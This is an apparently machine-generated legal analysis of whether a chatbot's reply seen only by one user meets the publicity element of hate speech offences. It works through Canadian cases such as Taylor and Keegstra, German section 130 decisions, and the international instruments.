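# Whether a private chatbot reply counts as public under hate speech law

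## What publicity means in hate speech law, and the exchange to be tested

Canada and most European countries have hate speech laws, which make it a crime to stir up hatred against people because of their race, religion, ethnic origin or a similar characteristic. The offences differ from country to country, but many cover only speech that is public, that the speaker spreads, or that a group of people is likely to hear. A remark made privately to a friend over dinner is usually not covered.

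That limit is hard to apply to chatbots. The company that runs one (the provider) may serve millions of people, which makes the activity look very public, but ordinarily only the person who asked (the user) sees each answer. If an answer contains racist propaganda, whether anyone has committed an offence may depend on whether text with a single reader counts as public. This report uses "private reply" for an answer that a chatbot generates at one user's request and shows only to that user, whether or not the law treats it as public.

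### The elements of the offence

In England and Wales, section 19 of the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to publish or distribute threatening, abusive or insulting written material if the person intends to stir up racial hatred or if, in all the circumstances, such hatred is likely to be stirred up. This offence has the four elements of a typical hate speech offence.

The protected group is the people whom the offence shields, here a group defined by race. Other offences shield groups defined by religion, sexual orientation or disability. The prohibited content is the kind of statement the offence covers. In section 19, the material must be threatening, abusive or insulting. Under section 319 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), the statement must incite or promote hatred, which the code now defines as an emotion "of an intense and extreme nature" that goes with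 vilification and detestation. A statement does not meet that standard merely because it humiliates or offends.

The mental element is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. Canada's section 319(2) applies only to someone who promotes hatred "wilfully". Section 19 is looser, since a likelihood of hatred can be enough. But an accused who did not intend to stir up hatred has a defence if he proves that he was unaware of what the material contained and had no reason to suspect it. A company whose system writes large amounts of text that no employee reads would want to rely on that defence.

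The remaining element is publicity, which requires that the speech be public, that somebody disseminate it, or that it go to more than a private circle. Section 19 includes this requirement in the verbs "publishes" and "distributes", which the Act limits to publication or distribution to the public or a section of the public. If two men say the same sentence about the same minority with the same intention, one through a loudspeaker and the other in his own kitchen, only the publicity element distinguishes their cases.

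### The forms of the publicity element

Drafting varies here more than one might expect, and the variations matter for a chatbot because each directs a court to a different fact.

Canada has two publicity requirements in a single section. Section 319(1) covers statements that incite hatred "in any public place" where a breach of the peace is likely to follow. A public place includes anywhere the public have access as of right or by invitation, express or implied, which suits a square or a shop better than a chat window. Section 319(2) covers statements "other than in private conversation", and the Supreme Court of Canada relied on that exception when it upheld the offence in *R v Keegstra* (1990). Machine-generated text may belong neither to a public place nor to a conversation, in which case it would fall outside section 319(1) but remain within section 319(2).

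The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June, amended the section. It added an offence of displaying certain hate and terrorist symbols, again "in any public place", and repealed a defence for opinions on religious subjects. It did not change the private conversation exception and contains nothing about machine-generated text, although chatbots were in everyday use by then.

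English law requires the audience to be "the public or a section of the public". Section 130(2) of the German Criminal Code is similar, punishing a person who "disseminates" hateful content "or makes it available to the public". Disseminating content means passing it to a wider circle of people, and each statute or its courts must settle how wide that circle must be. Making content available to the public means giving an open group of people access to it, whether or not anyone looks at it.

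Austria's incitement offence requires that the words become accessible to many people. Section 130(1) of the German code instead covers incitement "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace", so the size of the audience matters as evidence of what the words might cause.

Scotland does not require publicity, only at least one recipient. Under section 4 of the *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021*, it is enough that a person "communicates to another person" material that a reasonable person would consider threatening, abusive or insulting, intending to stir up racial hatred by doing so.

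### Why the element exists

One justification is that hatred does its damage by spreading. In *General Recommendation 15* (1993), the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the racial discrimination convention, recalls that states adopted the convention amid widespread fear of a revival of authoritarian ideologies. The committee considered them right to have treated a ban on disseminating ideas of racial superiority as crucial. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts of England and Wales, describes the hatred offences as aimed at incitement and the harmful activity against particular groups that may follow. On this account, words reach a listener, who then acts against the target. A larger audience makes it more likely that someone will act, but a single listener can do so alone. The argument is therefore a good reason to punish speech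 to large audiences first, but a rather poor reason to exempt speech to small ones altogether.

Public order is another justification. According to an article on Holocaust denial in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Germany's section 130 mainly protects public peace, meaning a general condition of legal security and peaceful coexistence among citizens. A remark heard by only one person does not ordinarily threaten that condition unless that person acts on it.

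Privacy is another reason not to punish private speech. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and a state that wanted to punish remarks between friends would have to use informers or interception to find out about them. With a chatbot, this argument fits the user better than the provider. She has an interest in asking ugly questions without the police monitoring her. A company that answers millions of strangers has a weaker claim that its correspondence is private, although a court could hardly reveal the company's replies without also revealing her questions.

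### The international texts

The international instruments behind these offences also differ on publicity, which explains some of the variety. The earliest is the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965). Article 4(a), as reproduced by the Carter Center, requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred". It lists incitement to racial discrimination separately, without mentioning dissemination or an audience. A state can therefore read the convention as requiring publicity for the offence of spreading racist ideas but not for incitement. Article 4 also requires states to act with due regard to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including freedom of expression.

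Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) requires states to ban the advocacy of hatred on national, racial or religious grounds when it amounts to inciting discrimination, hostility or violence. It does not use the words "public" or "dissemination". Advocacy perhaps implies an audience that the advocate hopes to persuade, but the article does not specify how large that audience must be.

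European Union law is more explicit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, and committing that act by "public dissemination or distribution of tracts, pictures or other material". It likewise requires them to punish denial of genocide only when the denial is public. Member states may limit the offences further to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. According to the preamble, full harmonisation of the criminal law is not currently possible. The decision does not define "publicly", so each country has had to decide for itself what counts as public.

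The fullest treatment of private messages comes from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong. Article 3 of the additional protocol on racism to its Convention on Cybercrime requires states to punish anyone who intentionally uses a computer system to distribute racist and xenophobic material "to the public" or otherwise make it available to the public. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the words "to the public" exclude private communications, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects in the same way as traditional letters.

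The explanatory report also offers a test, based primarily on whether the sender intends only a predetermined receiver to get the message. A court can infer that intention from the content, the technology, the security measures and the context. If a message goes to several people at once, their number and their relationship with the sender also matter. A password does not make a forum private if the operator would admit anyone, or anyone who meets certain criteria.

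These factors give mixed results for a private chatbot reply. The technology delivers the reply to one account, and the provider designed it to do so, which suggests a private communication. The relationship between provider and user suggests a public one, because they are strangers and anyone may open an account. A prosecutor might compare the service to the forum with the easily obtained password, but everybody who enters that forum finds the same posts, whereas a new chatbot account gives no access to earlier conversations. On balance, the test favours treating the reply as private. However, the Council of Europe wrote the test with chat rooms and newsgroups in mind, and warned at the start of the document that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

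The protocol also distinguishes racist threats, which are an offence even in private messages, from racist insults, which are an offence only in public ones. The distinction makes sense because a threat frightens the person who receives it even if no one else sees it.

### The test exchange

To compare legal systems it helps to hold the facts still. The test exchange is a hypothetical conversation. An adult, alone at home, asks a company's chatbot for a passage about a protected group, and the chatbot writes one. The passage urges its readers to hate the group and portrays the members as less than human. Its precise words do not matter. If she printed the passage as a leaflet and handed it out in the street, it would be criminal in the country concerned. The exchange then has five variants:

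- A: The user reads the reply, and nobody else does.
- B: Many users, each alone and unaware of the others, ask for much the same thing and receive similar text.
- C: The user forwards the reply to one friend.
- D: The user posts it on an open social media page.
- E: The chatbot gives the answer in a public thread, where anyone can read it.

The user in the example is an adult because Germany's section 130(2) separately punishes anyone who offers or supplies such content to a person under 18, and that offence does not require a public.

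Variant A is the simplest private reply, close to what Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, calls a "closed loop". Variant B consists of repeated separate replies. Each has at most one reader, but together they may have more readers than a newspaper, and a court would have to decide whether to add those readers up. In C and D, a person passes the text on, which is republication, and that person need not be the one responsible for the original reply. Variant E is mainly a control, with the same machine and text as A but a different setting.

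### Who is communicating

All the offences described above require someone to communicate something, and with a chatbot it is unclear who does. It could be the provider, because although no employee wrote the reply, the company built the system, runs it and delivers the output. Variant A would then be a message from one sender to one recipient, and Variant B a long series of such messages from the same sender.

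Suppose instead that the user communicates with a machine. Her prompt is then the only human statement in the exchange, and the reply resembles a draft she produces with an elaborate writing tool. In A, there is no "another person" for Scottish law and arguably no "private conversation" for Canadian law, if a conversation takes two people. She communicates with someone only when she forwards the text in C or posts it in D.

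It is also possible that nobody communicates the reply, because no human chose its words or meant them. A and B would then fall outside the offences whether or not they were public. The same result is harder to accept in E, where hateful text would be in full public view without a speaker.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report addresses the related case of internet companies that carry or host racist material. Such a company is not criminally liable for doing so unless it has the intent that domestic law requires, and it has no duty to monitor. A chatbot provider could invoke the same rule, but the rule fits it less well because a conduit carries words that someone else wrote, and a chatbot's reply has no other author unless the user counts as one.

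These disputes could end a real prosecution before the court considered publicity. This report therefore assumes that the law can hold some person, normally the provider, responsible for the reply, and that this person has the required mental element. The assumption favours the prosecutor, because a chatbot case may have no human offender. Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's framework decision requires member states to make companies liable both when a person in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit and when that person's poor supervision allows a subordinate to do so, but both grounds require a human to have committed the offence.

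Publicity also depends at least partly on the mental element, because the explanatory report's test begins with what the sender intends. In the test exchange, the provider intends what its design brings about. Each reply in A to D goes only to the user who asked for it, while the reply in E goes to everyone who can open the thread.

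## Canada: recorded telephone messages and the private conversation exception

The closest precedent for a chatbot that answers one person at a time involves a telephone answering machine in Toronto. From mid-1977, the Western Guard Party, a small white supremacist group, ran a line that anyone could call to hear a recorded message about a minute long. Each caller listened alone, but the party's leader, John Ross Taylor, still went to prison over the line. The case that followed is the fullest discussion in Canadian law of hateful messages that people hear individually.

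### The Western Guard Party's telephone line

The party hoped the recordings would attract members and promote its policies, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Communication No. 104/1981*, a summary of the case. Taylor wrote and recorded thirteen messages over two years. In them, he repeatedly claimed that Jewish conspirators controlled Canada's books, schools and media and were to blame for unemployment and inflation. The party handed out cards in the street and slipped them under doors, but the cards had only a maple leaf and an instruction to dial the number. The telephone directory listed the number as "White Power Message".

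Complaints about the line led in 1979 to what the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Legal Milestones* describes as the first tribunal hearing under section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which is not a criminal statute. Section 13(1) made it a discriminatory practice to communicate by telephone, "repeatedly", any matter likely to expose people to hatred or contempt because of their race, religion or another protected characteristic, or to cause such matter to be communicated. It did not require the communication to be public, made no exception for private conversations, and applied regardless of the speaker's intention.

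The tribunal ordered Taylor and the party to stop, but they carried on. In 1980 the Federal Court held them in contempt, fined the party $5,000 and sentenced Taylor to a year in prison. He served from October 1981 to March 1982, then restarted the line with new recordings, and the commission went back to court. By then the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms had come into force, and Taylor argued that section 13(1) violated its guarantee of freedom of expression.

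### The Supreme Court's judgment in *Taylor*

In *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Taylor* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld section 13(1) by four votes to three. All seven judges agreed that the section restricted expression but divided over whether the restriction was justified. Part of that dispute concerned privacy. Taylor's side argued that most callers probably agreed with the messages already, that anyone who disagreed could hang up, and that the section reached into private communications. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, an intervener, wanted the section to apply only to people who use the telephone to harass those they call.

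Chief Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, accepted some of this. People usually intend their telephone calls to be private, he wrote, and hateful expression usually does less harm in private. But an organisation can also use the telephone to reach a large part of the population, either by calling people or by playing them recordings. Although the conversations are nearly always one-to-one, "the overall effect of phone campaigns is undeniably public". Dickson therefore judged publicity by the campaign as a whole rather than call by call.

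He drew support from *Nealy v. Johnston* (1989), in which the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal considered another recorded line. An expert witness, René-Jean Ravault, told the tribunal that the telephone helped white supremacists reach people who felt bewildered by events they could not control. The tribunal concluded that the method was "particularly insidious" because callers have the impression of "direct, personal, almost private" contact with the speaker, although the means of communication is public, and have no realistic way to question the speaker's claims.

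Dickson also relied on the word "repeatedly", which he read as requiring something like a series of messages and so as directing the section at larger public schemes. He added that even a series of hateful calls to friends and acquaintances might fall outside the section, because such calls might not be likely to expose anyone to hatred. That reasoning applies less readily to a stranger who answers every caller.

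Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the three dissenters, thought that the section let the commission interfere with "the strictly private communication of ideas". In her view, the benefit was small, since only people already receptive to such messages were likely to seek them out, while the invasion of privacy could be serious. She thought the section wrongly covered, among other speech, information given by telephone to a single person who could hang up. She also objected that the section was vague, required no intention and allowed no defence of truth.

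The two opinions differ less over Taylor's telephone hate line than the vote suggests. McLachlin stressed that the case was about the breadth of section 13(1), not Taylor's own conduct, and she would have upheld his contempt conviction but reduced the sentence to three months. She never classified his line as a private conversation, although her description of a listener who can hang up fits his callers fairly well.

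The judgment has an important limit for a chatbot case because section 13(1) did not require publicity. The court only had to decide whether Parliament could justify a restriction that might affect private calls, not whether a recorded message heard by one caller is public for an offence that does require publicity. A prosecutor could cite Dickson's remark about phone campaigns as a persuasive argument, but it is not a ruling on that question.

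### The complaint to the United Nations

In July 1981, a few months before Taylor went to prison, he and the party complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the ICCPR. The Committee declared the complaint inadmissible on 6 April 1983 (*J. R. T. and the W. G. Party v. Canada*, 1984). In a passage the Supreme Court later quoted, the Committee said that the opinions Taylor wanted "to disseminate through the telephone system" clearly amounted to advocacy of racial or religious hatred, which Article 20(2) obliged Canada to prohibit. The Future of Free Speech notes that the complainants had also failed to exhaust their remedies in the Canadian courts.

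The committee evidently had no difficulty calling the telephone line "dissemination", even though each caller listened alone. This somewhat helps a prosecutor who wants to treat repeated separate replies as public. However, the result did not depend on that word, because Article 20(2) does not require a public audience. The committee also rejected the complaint without examining its merits, and it gave no guidance on a service that responds differently to each caller.

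### What became of section 13

Parliament extended section 13 to the internet in 2001 and repealed it in 2013, effective 2014. *Taylor*'s definition of hatred still applies in provincial human rights law, with some modifications, because the Supreme Court of Canada kept it in *Saskatchewan Human Rights Commission v. Whatcott* (2013).

The repeal of section 13 removed the federal provision that best fit chatbots. A company whose system keeps producing hateful passages causes them to be communicated repeatedly, whatever it intends. Once Parliament had extended section 13 to the internet, it would probably have applied to Variant B, where many users separately receive similar text. It probably would not have applied to Variant A, because one answer to one person is hardly repeated communication.

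When the court decided *Taylor*, a tribunal could only order the practice to stop, and the person could be imprisoned only for disobeying that order. Dickson considered this fair because, after such an order, nobody could plausibly claim not to know the messages' likely effect. From 1998, a tribunal could also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 as soon as it found a breach. So by the time section 13 covered the internet, a provider could have had to pay, without warning, for replies it had never read.

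Bill C-63, the government's 2024 online harms bill, would have restored a version of section 13, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Parliament did not revive the provision in the *Combatting Hate Act*. A federal case about hateful chatbot text would therefore have to rely mainly on the Criminal Code, which has stricter rules on publicity.

### Public places and section 319(1)

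Section 319(1) requires both a public place and a likely breach of the peace, and both conditions are hard to meet in Variant A. The user is at home, and even if a court treated an open website as a place, the public has no access to her conversation. A breach of the peace is also unlikely when the only person who has read the words is alone. Both conditions would be easier to meet if a chatbot spoke the same passage through a loudspeaker in a shopping centre.

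The new symbols offence also requires display in a public place. Religion Clause's *Canada Enacts New Hate Crime Law* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reports that section 319(2.2) came into force on 18 July and covers the swastika, the SS bolts and symbols associated mainly with a listed terrorist entity. If a chatbot draws a swastika for one user at home, nobody has displayed it in a public place, so the reform does not change the result for Variant A.

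### Section 319(2) and *Keegstra*

Section 319(2) is the more serious risk for a provider because it applies to statements in any setting except private conversation. Section 319(2.1), which Parliament added in 2022 to punish the wilful promotion of antisemitism through Holocaust denial, has the same exception.

The code defines "communicating" broadly to include communicating by telephone, by broadcasting or by "other audible or visible means". "Statements" include words recorded electronically, so text on a screen easily qualifies. The definition of "communicating" sets no minimum number of recipients, so if the provider is the one communicating, a message to one user can be enough unless the exception applies. Whether a reply is public enough for section 319(2) therefore depends entirely on the meaning of "private conversation", which the code does not define.

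The main guidance comes from *R v Keegstra*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Taylor*. James Keegstra, a high school teacher in Alberta, had taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories. Dickson, again writing for the majority, compared the two subsections. Because Parliament had excluded private conversations from section 319(2) instead of limiting the offence to public forums, he inferred that a private conversation stays exempt even in a place open to the public. This would cover two people talking quietly on a park bench.

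The Supreme Court of Canada (1990) held that it was reasonable to infer a subjective mental element about the type of conversation, so the accused's own intention matters as well as what eventually happens to the words. Dickson found support in section 183 of the code, which defines a "private communication" for the wiretapping rules. Under that definition, a message is private if the person who originates it can reasonably expect that nobody except the intended recipient will intercept it.

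On Dickson's reading, a person who intends a conversation to be private does not commit the offence if it becomes public "through accident or negligence". If a programming error placed the user's conversation on an open web page, the provider may have been careless, but on this reading that carelessness would not turn a reply intended to be private into a public one. The same point also matters when someone leaks a private message.

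These passages deserve weight because the private conversation exception was one reason the majority upheld section 319(2). But Keegstra was speaking to a classroom, so the court did not have to decide a close case about what counts as private, and it did not consider a conversation in which one side is software.

A later prosecution shows that the number of listeners does not by itself decide whether a conversation is private. David Ahenakew, a First Nations leader, was charged over antisemitic remarks he made in a speech and in a later interview, where the only listener was James Parker, a newspaper reporter. Chief Justice Laing (2006) recounts in *R. v. Ahenakew* that the trial judge had a reasonable doubt about the speech but convicted Ahenakew for the interview. Ahenakew appealed on both the meaning of "private conversation" and the question of intention. The conviction was overturned,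 and a second trial ended in an acquittal in 2009 because the judge was not satisfied that he had intended to promote hatred.

The case is therefore weak authority, but the trial judge's approach to the interview makes sense. A person who talks to a reporter on the record expects the reporter to publish the remarks. A chatbot provider has no comparable reason to expect an ordinary user to publish a reply, although some users do.

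### Advocating genocide under section 318

Section 318 makes it an offence to advocate or promote genocide. The code defines genocide as killing members of an identifiable group, or deliberately inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy it physically, with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. The section requires neither a public place nor a likely breach of the peace, and it has no exception for private conversations. Since that exception appears in the next section, a court would struggle to treat the omission as an oversight.

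The passage in the test exchange urges readers to hate a group and portrays its members as less than human, which is not necessarily advocacy of genocide. If the chatbot called for the group's extermination, however, the provider could no longer rely on the private setting, even in Variant A. It could still argue that advocating and promoting require more than producing words on request. In *Keegstra*, the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted "promotes" in section 319(2) as active support or instigation, which is more than simple encouragement. A court might give the word the same meaning in section 318, but that argument depends on what the provider did, not on how many people read the reply.

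### Variant A: whether the exchange is a private conversation

No Canadian court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's reply to one user falls within section 319(2). A prosecutor's simplest argument would be that only people can hold conversations, so the exception cannot apply to a chatbot's reply, and the provider has communicated hateful statements outside any private conversation.

This argument has the odd result that the exception would be available if a company employee typed a passage to a user in a private chat, but not if software wrote the same passage to the same user. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the prosecution's case. To prove that anyone communicated the statements, the prosecutor must treat the provider as communicating with the user through its software. The exchange then has two parties who both send and receive messages, so the prosecutor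 can hardly ignore the provider when arguing about whether there was a conversation.

Dickson's language also supports a broad reading of the exception. In *Keegstra* he referred to "a conversation or communication intended to be private", and in *Taylor* he recalled relying on the fact that section 319(2) did not affect "private communications". Neither phrase suggests that the exception covers only ordinary conversation between two people. Canadian courts also interpret a criminal provision in favour of the accused if it remains genuinely ambiguous after they apply the usual methods of interpretation.

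The recorded hate line would have had a weaker claim to the exception than a chatbot reply. Taylor's callers could not reply to the recording, and the tribunal in *Nealy* objected to this lack of any chance to question or contradict the speaker. A chatbot user can ask for evidence, disagree, or tell the system to argue the opposite, so the exchange has the form of a conversation whether or not the system understands it.

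A provider can invite the whole country to use its service and still give private replies, because open access determines who may begin a conversation, not who hears it. A crisis helpline accepts calls from anyone, but people would not ordinarily call what a volunteer tells a caller public. The section 183 definition leads to the same conclusion, because in Variant A the provider addresses the reply to one account and can reasonably expect that no outsider will intercept it. The provider may keep a copy, but as a party to the exchange it would ordinarily have one.

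A prosecutor has a better argument from the purpose of the exception. Dickson explained it as showing Parliament's concern for "the privacy of the individual", which describes the user much better than a company. A court might therefore hold that the exception protects what she writes but does not protect a business on the other side of the conversation. But section 319(2) exempts statements made in private conversation without distinguishing between the parties, and it is hard to call the same conversation private for her and public for the provider. Variant A therefore probably falls outside section 319(2), though the purpose of the exception is the main reason for doubt.

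### Variant B: repeated separate replies and the recorded hate line

In Variant B, each user has an exchange like the one in Variant A. The prosecutor must show that many private conversations can together amount to a public communication, and would cite *Taylor*, where the majority found that a long series of one-to-one calls had a public effect. Copyright law can likewise treat separate transmissions of the same work as a communication to the public. The provider would answer that a chatbot is not comparable to a recording, because it writes new text in response to each prompt, while Taylor recorded his words in advance.

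If a chatbot gives many users the same conspiracy theory in different words, a court could treat the answers as the same message, as the tribunal did when it described a common theme in Taylor's recordings. The tribunal ordered Taylor to stop communicating the "subject matter" of thirteen scripts, not just the scripts themselves, and the second contempt case concerned four later recordings. He complained that the order was too vague to obey, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that the tribunal's reasons made its meaning clear.

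Choosing the message in advance is more important. Taylor decided what every caller would hear. *Nealy* also involved an identifiable human speaker. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal recorded that Randy Johnston told an investigator he had narrated the messages and leased the telephone in his own name. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has not chosen the hateful passage in this way and may have tried to stop its system from writing it. Dickson assumed that the people behind repeated hate messages "are seeking to gain converts to their position", which is not usually true of a company selling a writing assistant.

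An extremist group could set up a chatbot and instruct it to turn every conversation towards claims of a Jewish conspiracy. The software would compose new sentences for each user, but the group would have chosen the message beforehand and offered it to anyone who came. The service would closely resemble Taylor's telephone line, and it might be more effective because it could respond to users' doubts, which a recording could not do. The fixed recording was good evidence that Taylor had chosen what to spread, and standing instructions to a chatbot could prove the same about the group.

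The user's prompt also distinguishes a chatbot reply from Taylor's messages, although not always. A person who dialled the number on one of Taylor's cards might not have known what the message would say, whereas the user in the test exchange asks for the hateful passage. She is a clearer example of McLachlin's willing listener than most of Taylor's callers were. The majority thought hate lines could do harm even when listeners were willing, because they could influence people who were unsettled and open to persuasion. But someone who asks a chatbot for propaganda may already believe it, or may want it for a novel or a lesson. A user who asks an ordinary question about housing and receives an attack on a minority is in much the same position as a caller who knew only about the maple leaf.

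The statutory wording is also a reason for caution, because section 13(1) contained the word "repeatedly", which directed a tribunal to look at the series of messages. Section 319(2) does not contain that word, and it exempts private conversations without limiting how many one person may have. A doctor who sees forty patients in a day, for example, has had forty private conversations. To treat the provider differently, a court would have to apply the campaign reasoning from a human rights statute to a criminal offence that can lead to prison.

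That step could also weaken the legal justification for the offence itself. Dickson acknowledged in *Taylor* that the exemption for private communications had helped him to uphold section 319(2). That justification becomes weaker as courts remove more one-to-one exchanges from the exemption. An ordinary chatbot's repeated separate replies therefore probably remain private conversations under Canadian criminal law. If somebody has built a chatbot to spread hatred, a court could reasonably follow *Taylor* and treat the service as a public campaign, although it would be the first to do so under section 319(2).

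The number of replies may matter more to the mental element. In *R v Buzzanga and Durocher* (1979), two men who had distributed handbills attacking French Canadians claimed the handbills were satire meant to provoke the government into helping the French-speaking minority. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that people promote hatred "wilfully" only if they want that result or foresee it as certain or substantially certain. A provider could honestly say it did not foresee one strange answer. That claim would be much harder to believe if its own records contained thousands of similar answers and it had changed nothing, even if every conversation had been private.

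## Germany: letters, closed chat groups and dissemination

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which makes incitement to hatred (*Volksverhetzung*) a crime, contains several offences, each with its own rule about the audience. German law has no general exception for private conversation like the one in Canada's section 319(2). If an adult reads a chatbot's reply alone, however, most of the offences do not apply because their audience requirement is not met. Two require no audience beyond the user: supplying hateful content to a minor, and producing or obtaining it in order to spread it.

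### The offences in section 130

The section began as a ban on inciting class struggle. According to *Hate speech im Internet*, a set of German course notes on criminal law, lawmakers rewrote it in 1960 after antisemitic and Nazi incidents, hoping to stop such agitation before it gained momentum. They have extended it several times since. Five of its offences matter here:

| Offence | Audience required | Maximum sentence |
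|---|---|---|
| Incitement (paragraph 1) | No fixed number, but the words must be suited to disturbing the public peace | Five years |
| Dissemination (paragraph 2, no. 1) | A wider circle of people, or the public | Three years |
| Supply to a minor (paragraph 2, no. 1) | One person under 18 | Three years |
| Preparation (paragraph 2, no. 2) | None, but the person must intend dissemination, public access or supply to a minor | Three years |
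| Holocaust denial (paragraph 3) | The public or a meeting | Five years |

Paragraphs 1 and 2 cover much the same statements. These stir up hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, call for violence or arbitrary measures against it, or attack its members' human dignity by abusing or maliciously maligning them. The passage in the test exchange is such a statement, so only the audience is in dispute.

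Denying the Holocaust is an offence under paragraph 3 only if someone does it publicly or at a meeting, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. A newer offence of denying other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes has the same limit, according to the wording given in a 2022 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. A reply to one user at home is neither public nor part of a meeting. However, paragraph 2 also applies to content that denies the Holocaust, so a chatbot's answer denying the gas chambers raises the same questions about dissemination, minors and preparation as the test passage.

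### From "writings" to "content"

Until the end of 2020, paragraph 2 applied to a *Schrift* (writing), the term used in MELA Project's *German Criminal Code Section 130* (2018). The code also treated sound recordings, images and data storage media as writings, so a court dealing with the internet had to identify a storage medium. According to juraexamen.info, a website for German law students, the characters of a social media post on a screen were not permanent enough to be a writing, but the website's server, which held a copy of the post, counted as a data storage medium.

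A reform that took effect in January 2021 replaced "writing" with "content" in the Criminal Code. Section 11(3) now defines content as anything contained in writings, recordings, data stores, images or other physical forms, and anything transmitted by information or communication technology, even if it is not stored. A chatbot's reply is therefore content as soon as it reaches the user's screen, even if neither the user nor the provider keeps a copy.

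The bill behind the reform, Bundestag *Drucksache 19/19859*, also changed "make publicly accessible" to "make accessible to the public" in other offences, matching the wording section 130 already used. The old phrase could suggest that the act itself had to happen in public, whereas the new one focuses on the people who gain access. Whether a chatbot reply is accessible to the public therefore depends on whether anyone else could have obtained the same content, not on whether the user was alone in her flat or the provider's website is open to all.

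### Letters and the public peace

Paragraph 1 requires that the words, in their circumstances, gave good reason to fear a disturbance of the public peace, but not that one actually occurred. Trips-Hebert, in *Öffentliches Billigen von Völkerrechtsverbrechen und anderen Straftaten*, a briefing for the German parliament on the public approval of crimes, quotes a legal commentary that considers how widely a statement spread, its intended audience, and the social conditions at the time.

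The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) has interpreted "public peace" fairly narrowly. In *1 BvR 2150/08* (2009), a case about a planned neo-Nazi gathering in Wunsiedel, it upheld a ban on glorifying Nazi rule. But it also held that the state may not punish opinions merely because they disturb people or poison the intellectual climate. There must be a danger that the words will lead to aggression or lawbreaking.

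A letter can meet this test even if only one person opens it. German courts consider whether the sender had to expect its contents to become known to a wider public. A letter to a newspaper may well qualify, because editors publish letters, but a letter to a discreet friend ordinarily does not.

This left a gap for hate mail sent to members of the group it attacked. A Jewish community that receives an antisemitic letter may prefer not to publicise it, in which case the letter may never threaten the public peace. If the letter abuses Jews in general, it may not count as a personal insult to whoever opens it. In 2021 parliament closed the gap with section 192a, which punishes anyone who sends such abuse "without being asked" to a member of the group.

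The user in the test exchange asked for the passage, so section 192a does not apply. It might apply if a Jewish user asked an ordinary question about housing and the chatbot replied with antisemitic abuse. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the provider had at least accepted that this could happen.

### Dissemination and the pub landlord

The leading decision on giving hateful material to a single person is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 9 November 2011, 1 BvR 461/08* (2011). The court overturned the conviction of an elderly Nazi sympathiser who had given papers to a pub landlord in Thuringia, because the landlord was the only recipient and there was no sign that the papers would go any further.

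According to the full German text, BVerfG's *1 BvR 461/08* (2011), the man, then about 80, became agitated in the pub in April 2005 while a documentary about the Second World War was on television. Two days later he returned, found the landlord alone, and gave him a folder containing two speeches and several essays. One essay claimed that science had disproved the existence of gas chambers, and another called the Holocaust a convenient lie. The landlord took the folder to the police on his brother's advice.

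The regional court in Mühlhausen fined the man €2,100 for disseminating the essays. It reasoned that a landlord can reach a larger audience, his guests, and that the man had hoped the landlord would leave the papers out in the bar or hand them to anyone interested. Once the landlord had the folder, the man could no longer control who saw it. The court also thought the essays could stir up a receptive audience and so disturb the public peace.

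The constitutional court held that this went beyond the meaning of "disseminate". Dissemination means making material available to a larger circle of people that the sender can no longer control. Giving one copy to one person can be enough if the sender wants or expects the recipient to pass it on to such a circle. German lawyers call this chain distribution. But it requires specific evidence, and the landlord's job, even combined with his failure to object to the man's views, was not enough.

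The court relied on earlier decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court. In 2004 it held that giving material to particular individuals counts as dissemination only if it is established that they will pass it on. In a 2009 case about child abuse images, the Federal Court of Justice added that the abstract risk of a recipient passing something on, which nearly always exists, is not enough. Any reader of a letter can photocopy it, so a rule based on that risk would make almost every letter count as dissemination.

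A sender can also disseminate material by giving it to many people directly. An activist who hands the same leaflet to passers-by one at a time is disseminating it, even though each person receives it alone. The landlord's case would have looked more like dissemination if the man had carried a folder to every pub in the district.

### The Frankfurt police chats

In a closed chat group, one message reaches several people at once, but the sender usually knows who they are. The best-known German case began in 2018, when investigators looking into threats against a Frankfurt lawyer found far-right messages on police officers' phones. One WhatsApp group, named "Itiotentreff" (a misspelling of "meeting of idiots"), was made up mostly of officers from a police station in central Frankfurt. The case also covered other chats with up to 28 participants, some of them from outside the police.

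According to *Court*, Aussiedlerbote's news report on the decision, prosecutors charged six people, five of whom had been police officers at the time, with sharing prohibited images and videos between autumn 2014 and autumn 2018. These mainly showed symbols of unconstitutional organisations, such as Nazi emblems, and hateful content. The messages included racist and antisemitic statements.

The Frankfurt Regional Court refused to open a trial, and in 2024 the Higher Regional Court dismissed the prosecutors' appeal. Aussiedlerbote's *OLG* names the "Itiotentreff" group as the focus of the indictment. The appeal court found no sufficient suspicion because the offences require distributing the content, and sharing it in these chats did not count as distribution.

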